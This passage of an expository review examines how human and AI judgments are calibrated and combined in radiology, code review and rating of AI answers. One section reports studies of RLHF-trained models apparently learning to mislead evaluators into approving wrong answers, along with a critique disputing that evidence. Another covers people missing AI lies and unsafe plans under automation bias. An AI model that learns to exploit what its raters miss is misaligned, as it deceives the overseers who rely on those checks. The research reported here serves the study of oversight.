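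Double counting can also create false reassurance. If the program gives a 10% chance of disease and the clinician says "no disease" only because of that estimate, the rule gives a combined chance of 2.4%. The patient's chance is still 10%, and they may never have the test that would reveal the disease.

Even if clinicians answer before they see the program's output, the two judgments will usually still be somewhat dependent, because both may be based on the same scan. A hospital with enough verified cases could correct for much of this overlap by measuring the clinician's sensitivity and false-positive rate separately for patients with low, medium and high probabilities from the program.

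### What a combined probability leaves out

Even without double counting, a combined probability can be wrong for groups of patients that the clinician can tell apart. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically, defining calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. The weakest form treats all cases as one group, like the doctor who tells everyone "34%". The strongest requires the right probability for every distinguishable case.

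The best possible combination of a program's probabilities and a single human answer provably stays calibrated for the groups that the program's output distinguishes, but generally not for the groups that the human distinguishes. Suppose a clinician recognises two kinds of patient, one with a 60% chance of disease and the other with a 90% chance, and says "disease" about both. If the program can't tell them apart, the combination must give both the same probability. With equal numbers of each, that probability would be 75%, which is correct on average but 15 percentage points too high for the first kind and 15 too low for the second.

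In a simulation where the human and the program used overlapping information, their combined judgments had an expected calibration error of 0 for the program's groups and 0.09 for the human's groups. When they used unrelated information, the error for the human's groups was 0.14. The combined judgments can still be more accurate than those of the human or the program alone, because even a one-word answer from the human may add information that the program lacks.

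A hospital could ask the clinician for a probability instead of a yes or no to recover some of what is lost. But people often misjudge their own certainty, which is partly why Kerrigan and colleagues used answers without probabilities. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting several human answers for each case, or recalibrating the program so that it is also accurate within the human's groups.

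They also prove that using Kerrigan and colleagues' rule to combine a program's probability with a person's answer reduces accuracy if the program already extracts everything the image can reveal and the person saw only that image. The person's answer contains no new evidence, but the rule treats it as if it did.

Their experiments broadly agree with the theory. On distorted photographs that people and a program had both classified, the best-calibrated version of the program never produced the best combination. On images of skin lesions, the researchers used other computer models to simulate the human. When the simulated human was given only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated image program did produce the best combination. These models are a weak substitute for dermatologists, but the theory predicts this difference between the two experiments. Clinicians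 add most to the combination when they know something about the patient that the program doesn't.

### Sending each case to the clinician or the program

Delegation avoids combining the clinician's and the AI's probabilities. A router, usually another program, assigns each patient to either the clinician or the AI, so each diagnosis keeps the calibration of whichever made it. But Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the router makes the fewest possible errors only if its own estimates are fine-grained enough to identify the cases where the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right.

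The doctor's private knowledge makes this difficult. Suppose that for patients with a certain X-ray, the AI is right 80% of the time. The doctor is right 95% of the time about the half who mention a relevant past illness, and 60% of the time about the others. A router that uses only the X-ray has to compare the AI with the doctor's average accuracy, 77.5%, so it sends every patient to the AI, for 20 errors per 100 patients. A router that also used the patient's history would send those who mention the illness to the doctor and the rest to the AI, for 12.5 errors per 100.

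More training data would not solve the problem if the data never included the past illness. If the router could predict the doctor's answers well enough from the X-ray, the hospital would have less need for the doctor. Delegation therefore works least well in the cases where the doctor can add the most to what the X-ray shows.

### Calibrating the AI against the doctor's confidence

A perfectly calibrated program can still mislead a sensible doctor. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that this can happen when the program's probabilities are right on average but wrong at particular levels of the doctor's own confidence.

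| | AI says 40% | AI says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks disease unlikely | 10% | 60% |
| Doctor thinks disease likely | 70% | 60% |
| All patients | 40% | 60% |

Suppose treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 65%. Among patients the doctor thinks are likely to be ill, the doctor should then treat those to whom the AI assigns a 40% chance of disease, but not those to whom it assigns 60%. A doctor who takes a higher AI probability as a stronger reason to treat would not do this. More practice might not help, since the doctor would have to learn that a higher AI probability sometimes means disease is less likely.

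The proposed solution is to calibrate the program separately at each level of the doctor's confidence. The doctor would record an opinion first, and the AI would then show 10%, 60%, 70% or 60%, depending on the row. The doctor could use that number in the ordinary way, but it would partly reflect the doctor's own opinion. The hospital therefore could not treat it as an independent second opinion, and putting it into Kerrigan and colleagues' rule would count the doctor's opinion twice.

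Separate calibration also requires more verified cases. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez divided human confidence into three levels and AI confidence into eight, which makes 24 groups. They excluded groups with fewer than 30 judgments. A rare disease might not provide enough cases to fill the groups.

The data came from 471 people who had made judgments with AI advice in four tasks, such as identifying a city from a photograph. People did better with advice than without it in all four tasks, but they beat the AI alone only in the city task, where the AI's confidence fitted best with their own. The tasks differ in too many ways to show that the better fit was the reason.

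Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then tested this directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards. The players could change their guesses after seeing an AI's probability that the card was red. In three of the groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied which cards the players saw so that the AI's confidence fitted better or worse with theirs.

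Players who had started with the worse colour were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the better one when the fit was good. But these groups had seen differently biased selections of cards, which could have affected their choices in other ways. The researchers avoided that problem with a fourth group, which saw cards selected in the same way as the worst-fitting group but had an AI recalibrated against players' confidence. The gain was only about two percentage points, and the evidence was weak for players who had started with the worse colour. The theory explains how a calibrated AI can fail, but recalibrating the AI this way has so far had little effect.

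### How radiologists weigh an AI's probabilities

The best evidence on how doctors combine AI advice with their own judgment, without a set formula, comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 227 radiologists gave probabilities for abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's probabilities and with and without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

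The AI agreed with that standard more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Its advice moved the radiologists' probability estimates towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The advice improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced accuracy when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI had not used, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

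To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues studied 68 radiologists who had read the same patients' X-rays with and without AI. They worked with odds, which are the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The AI's evidence enters as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the AI's output would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. This equation described the radiologists' behaviour best:

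**log odds with AI = 0.88 × log odds without AI + 0.26 × log likelihood ratio of the AI's output**

Both weights in the equation should be 1. Suppose a radiologist gives an abnormality a 30% chance, and the AI's output is ten times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the correct combined probability is 81%. According to the equation, the radiologist would say 46%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI's evidence automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

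The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow estimates the chance of one at 40%. The AI then gives 30%, probably based on the same shadow. Because that figure is lower than the radiologist's, it may be a reason for less concern. But a radiologist who followed the equation would treat it as further evidence of an abnormality, because it is three times the usual rate, and would raise the estimate to about 50%.

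The two mistakes partly offset each other, which complicates training. If the hospital persuaded this radiologist to give the AI full weight without allowing for the overlap, the estimate would rise to 72%. Agarwal and colleagues show that ignoring the overlap can make correct AI information harmful, while underweighting alone never does. Teaching radiologists to recognise when the AI is repeating what they have already seen may therefore be more urgent than teaching them to give it more weight.

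Given these mistakes, the researchers calculated that it would be best to leave most cases to either the AI or a radiologist working without it. That conclusion depends on how radiologists behaved in an experiment with an AI that was new to them, and their behaviour may change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists after a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lung. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of its positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned how reliable the AI was or become less critical of it, and the rejection rate alone can't show which.

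Radiologists also differ in how much AI helps them. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 48% became more accurate on average with AI. A later analysis that they cite found larger gains among radiologists whose beliefs about their own accuracy were better calibrated. This makes sense, because a radiologist who doesn't know when to doubt a reading can't tell when to follow the AI's advice instead.

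### When a program's confidence rubs off

Working with an AI can change how confident people are in their own judgments. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was well calibrated. Without it, the participants were right about 64% of the time.

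Participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed closer to it after they stopped working with the AI, but their accuracy did not change. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made their calibration worse. Before they worked with the AI, more confident participants tended to be slightly more accurate, but this relationship had disappeared by the later stages.

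Telling participants after each prediction whether they had been right weakened the drift, but doctors seldom get such quick feedback. The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so practice may explain some of the change in confidence. Guessing incomes also differs greatly from diagnosing patients. Still, the result suggests that errors could become harder to detect, because a doctor who has become more confident without becoming more accurate may ask for fewer second opinions, even on cases where the AI gave no advice.

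The same influence can be useful if the AI expresses less confidence. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) taught 300 novices to estimate the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 cells, seeing the right answer after each, then another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged cells without feedback or AI.

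Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, but the researchers displayed them in three ways.

| What participants saw | Calibration of the display | Effect on participants' later calibration |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original, cautious probabilities | Poor, because the AI was right more often than they implied | Improved |
| Recalibrated probabilities, mostly near 0% or 100% | Good | No clear change |
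| "Blast" or "non-blast" only | No probabilities | No clear change |

In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, the calibration part of the Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, roughly equivalent to narrowing the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 25 percentage points to 20. Participants had started out far too certain, and only the cautious display showed them less certain estimates to follow.

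The cautious group learned to be less certain about everything, but did not learn which cells were harder to classify. Accuracy improved by about three percentage points in all three groups, and the cautious group showed no clear advantage in telling blasts from other cells. General caution is an improvement for an overconfident novice but could make an already cautious expert worse. Participants took the test in the same session, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts.

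### What number the AI should display

An AI's probabilities are calibrated if the diagnoses it rates at 80% are correct 80% of the time. Displaying calibrated probabilities is the usual advice, but it does not always produce the best decisions. It does let a doctor compare the figure with the risks of treatment, and a hospital can audit the figure or use it in a formula. Nalisnick and colleagues describe an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to do better when the AI's confidence was deliberately skewed, and another by Cao and colleagues in which displaying confidence helped whether or not it was calibrated.

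If people give an AI too little weight, exaggerating its confidence could compensate, but the exaggeration might have to be extreme. Suppose half of all patients have a disease and an AI's calibrated probability for one of them is 91%, a likelihood ratio of 10. The AI would have to display about 99.99% for a radiologist who gives it a weight of 0.26 to respond as strongly as the evidence warrants. That number would badly mislead a colleague who took it literally, or the same radiologist after learning to trust the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' results suggest that doctors' responses can change substantially within two years, so a hospital would have to keep adjusting the exaggeration.

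The studies disagree partly because they have different goals. Exaggerated AI confidence may improve decisions people make with the AI today, while cautious confidence may improve the judgments they later make alone. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez want the AI's stated confidence to make sense alongside the doctor's own. Li and colleagues suggest matching the AI's stated confidence to the user, such as by expressing less confidence to overconfident people. A single confidence number is unlikely to serve all of these purposes.

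*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and labelling any altered version used for teaching. This is a sensible minimum for a hospital. Its log should contain the calibrated probability, the number the doctor saw, and the doctor's own probability before and after seeing it. Without all four, an auditor couldn't tell whether a badly calibrated final judgment came from the program, the display or the doctor's response. Before altering the display, the hospital should test the change in a randomised trial that measures doctors' performance with and without the AI.

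### When nobody checks the diagnosis

Every measure of calibration requires knowing who had the disease. Clinicians usually test the patients they are most worried about, so verification bias can distort a reliability table as well as an estimate of sensitivity. In this invented example, the stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

| Stated probability | Patients | Have the disease | Tested | Disease found | Rate among tested patients | Rate if untested patients count as healthy |
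|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 180 | 150 | 83% | 75% |

A stated 20% probability of disease seems much too low if the hospital looks only at the patients it tested, and twice as high as it should be if the hospital assumes that everyone else was healthy. The distortion is smaller at 80%, because doctors test most patients given that probability.

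AI advice can change the table without changing anyone's calibration. If reassuring AI advice led doctors to test only 60 of the 500 patients in the first row, and they found 30 cases, the figure in the last column would fall from 10% to 6%. The hospital might conclude that its judgments overestimated risk and recalibrate the program to display lower probabilities. Doctors would then have even less reason to test these patients, and the next recalibration could lower the probabilities again. Each version would appear well calibrated against recorded disease while more patients went undiagnosed.

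Testing a random sample of the untested patients would break this cycle. In the first row, a sample of 80 of the 400 untested patients would include about ten cases, and counting each of those cases five times would give the correct 20%. The 95% margin of error would be about five percentage points, which is small enough to reject both 10% and 50% but too large to detect a small drift in calibration.

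Agarwal and colleagues avoided selective testing by having the five specialists assess every patient. But their standard can distort measured calibration in another way, because it counts an abnormality as present only if the specialists' average probability is above 50%. If that average was 40% for each of ten patients, about four might have the abnormality, but the standard would count none. A radiologist who correctly said 40% would appear to have overestimated the risk. The study's main results held when the researchers used the specialists' average probability instead of a yes or no. The average is a better choice for checking calibration when the truth is uncertain.

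## Using the same methods for code review and for human checking of AI output

Like hospitals, software companies and people who check AI answers know only about the mistakes that somebody notices. Both have rough counterparts to the autopsy, the malpractice claim and the second opinion.

| In medicine | In software | In checking AI answers | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopsy | Thorough testing and inspection of released code | Comparison with an answer key that experts wrote without time pressure | Engineers can inspect any code at any time, and an AI may know more than the experts |
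| Malpractice claim | An incident report, or a change that engineers undo | A user's complaint | Undoing a change is much easier than suing, and may only mean that plans changed |
| Second opinion | Code review | A second rater | Code review usually comes before release, and developers can train an AI on raters' verdicts |

Software has one clear advantage, which is that engineers can still run a change after a reviewer rejects it to see whether it would have failed. They can therefore avoid the selective labels problem that arose in the bail trial.

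### Twice the code, no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, or proposed sets of code changes. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly.

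Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues reason that reverts should have risen if weaker review had let through much more faulty code. That is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a revert, like a malpractice claim, requires someone to notice the problem, and people who read less of the code may also notice fewer faults after release. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and engineers revert 40% of those, or 20. If 80 were faulty and engineers reverted only 25% of them, there would still be 20 reverts.

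The company's data also don't link each revert to the change it undid, so they don't show how often engineers had to undo code written by AI. AI-labelled pull requests were less likely than others to be reverts themselves, but this only shows who or what wrote the reverts.

Engineers can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, and AI makes repairs quicker to write. After allowing for differences between developers, the researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests and 1.4-fold for reverts. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same repository, but this test would miss a fix by a colleague or a fault that took a month to appear.

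The study had no incident reports, which would have added serious failures that engineers fixed without a revert. Incident reports would still leave out security holes that nobody had yet exploited.

AI also created more opportunities for error, which it seldom does in a hospital. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, so if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, users would face about three times as many of them.

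Studies of the code itself have had mixed results. He and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that code in open-source projects became more complex in the long term after the projects adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Another study they cite found that programmers rewrote code from AI agents more often than other code. But a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues found that code written with AI help was no harder for other developers to maintain. Complexity and rewriting are only warning signs, so to compare the number of faults, a company could have engineers test and inspect a random sample of changes from before and after it adopted AI, without telling them which period each change came from.

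### An AI that learns what its raters miss

Developers use people's ratings of AI answers to train models as well as to measure the answers' quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the AI to give answers that the second model scores highly. An AI trained this way could learn to make mistakes that raters overlook, whereas tumours don't adapt to what radiologists miss.

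*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes per answer to judge the answers, and 10 students ten minutes per program to judge the programs. The students could write and run their own tests. None of the participants knew whether an output came from before or after the RLHF training.

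After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. The false-approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task | What the training rewarded | False approvals before training | False approvals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
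| Questions | Predicted ratings from general chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

At the rates in the first row, an AI that got 500 of 1,000 answers wrong both before and after training would appear to have improved greatly. Evaluators would record 295 errors before training and about 175 after it.

These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the models to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but dispute the evidence that this happened in the original study.

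*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and that in a simulated marketplace it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. This offers some separate support, but it doesn't replace the false-approval figures, because misleading language isn't the same as a wrong answer that a careful rater missed.

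### Dividing the work between human and AI raters

People may still catch some of an AI's errors if they judge only the answers that are difficult for it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for users. An AI rater with a search engine correctly judged whether a sentence was accurate 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

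The AI was less reliable on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was correct on 60.5% of them, while a majority vote of people was correct on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

The researchers then tested ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or its confidence made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right (79.3% accuracy, compared with 71.3% without help) and did no clear harm when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). With this form of help, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%.

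Practice may explain part of that last gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% without help for the human raters, and search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate overall.

This division of work also left more than half of the AI's errors unchecked. The published percentages imply that it made about 236 errors, and that about 125 of them were on sentences that no person checked because the AI's confidence was above the threshold. A company that used the system would need to check a random sample of high-confidence verdicts, just as a hospital needs to check cases on which its doctors and AI agree.

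A larger study found less benefit from combining human and AI judgments. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI had lied or planned something unsafe. In one condition, people saw three possible answers from the AI model Sonnet, with a short argument for each. The majority verdict of three people was right 62.5% of the time without this help and 61.7% with it.

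That small change conceals a large shift in which questions people got wrong. The following counts come from the published percentages.

| Per 1,000 questions | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Only the people wrong | 155 | 107 |
| Both the people and Sonnet wrong | 220 | 276 |
| All human errors | 375 | 383 |

With AI help, people made fewer errors on questions that Sonnet got right and more on questions it got wrong, as automation bias would predict. Their overall accuracy was about the same as without help, but they were less useful as a check on Sonnet. They also correctly judged fewer unsafe plans (81.2%, down from 89.7%) and more safe ones.

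Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison was observational, so differences between the raters in the two conditions could explain some of the shift. Sonnet's answers in the comparison also sometimes differed from the suggestions people saw. Still, a second AI model, Gemini, produced a similar pattern with a different kind of help.

If someone could always tell whether to trust the people's answer or Sonnet's, the combined accuracy would be 78.0%. But across 260 tests of rules for choosing between human and AI answers, the best rule in each test was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two alone. Dividing the work by confidence helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, as it was in the study by Jain and colleagues.

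### When the AI is right and the answer key is wrong

All of these comparisons treat the answer key as the truth, which becomes risky once an AI is more accurate than the people who wrote the key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, using specialists' solutions as the key. At first, GPT-6 Astra appeared to have got several problems wrong. The researchers then consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in the human solutions to all but one of these problems. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions, bringing its final score to 49 out of 50.

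The problem is common in older tests too. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 250 questions, drawn from four sets, for which automatic graders had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. Only 12 of the rejections were due to model errors. In 143 cases the question or the key was flawed, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, sometimes only because the answer gave the same formula in a different form.

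But rechecking only the rejected answers creates a new bias. Epidemiologists call this discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference standard, advises against it. Suppose an AI gets 40 of 1,000 questions wrong and the answer key is wrong on 60, including 15 where both give the same wrong answer. They disagree on the AI's other 25 errors and the answer key's other 45.

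| What the experts recheck | Errors attributed to the AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 |
| The 70 disagreements | 25 |
| The 70 disagreements and the 930 agreements | 40 |

The AI looks worse than it is when scored against the original key, and better than it is when experts recheck only the disagreements. Instead of reading all 930 agreements, experts could check a random third of them and weight the results.

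Shared errors are more likely if the people who write the answer key use AI, as some of the specialists in Chandra and colleagues' study did. Flaws in a question can also go unnoticed when graders accept an answer to it. Ansari and colleagues checked every question in a set of 50 on condensed matter physics and found flaws in 30. Graders had previously accepted at least one of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on 36 of the 50, so at least 16 of those 36 were flawed. An audit of only the questions where graders rejected every answer would have missed them.

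Adjudicators, the experts who decide which answer is right, should therefore try the problem before reading either answer. For the condensed matter questions, reviewers outlined their own approach before they read the official solution. But for the 250 rejected answers, reviewers also saw the model's answer and a preliminary AI-written review, which could have swayed them. When two reviewers judged the same case, they agreed on the source of the error only 71% of the time, and a third reviewer settled the rest.

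It would also help if adjudicators didn't know which answer came from the AI and which from the key. They need to be able to decide that a question has no single right answer, and any correction to the key should apply to every person and program taking the test. Where possible, adjudicators should rely on evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation, such as running the code or calculating the same quantity by another method.

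An adjudicator who couldn't have solved a problem may still be able to check a solution. Researchers can test this by planting errors in verified solutions. If the adjudicator misses most of the errors, their approval of the AI's answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct.
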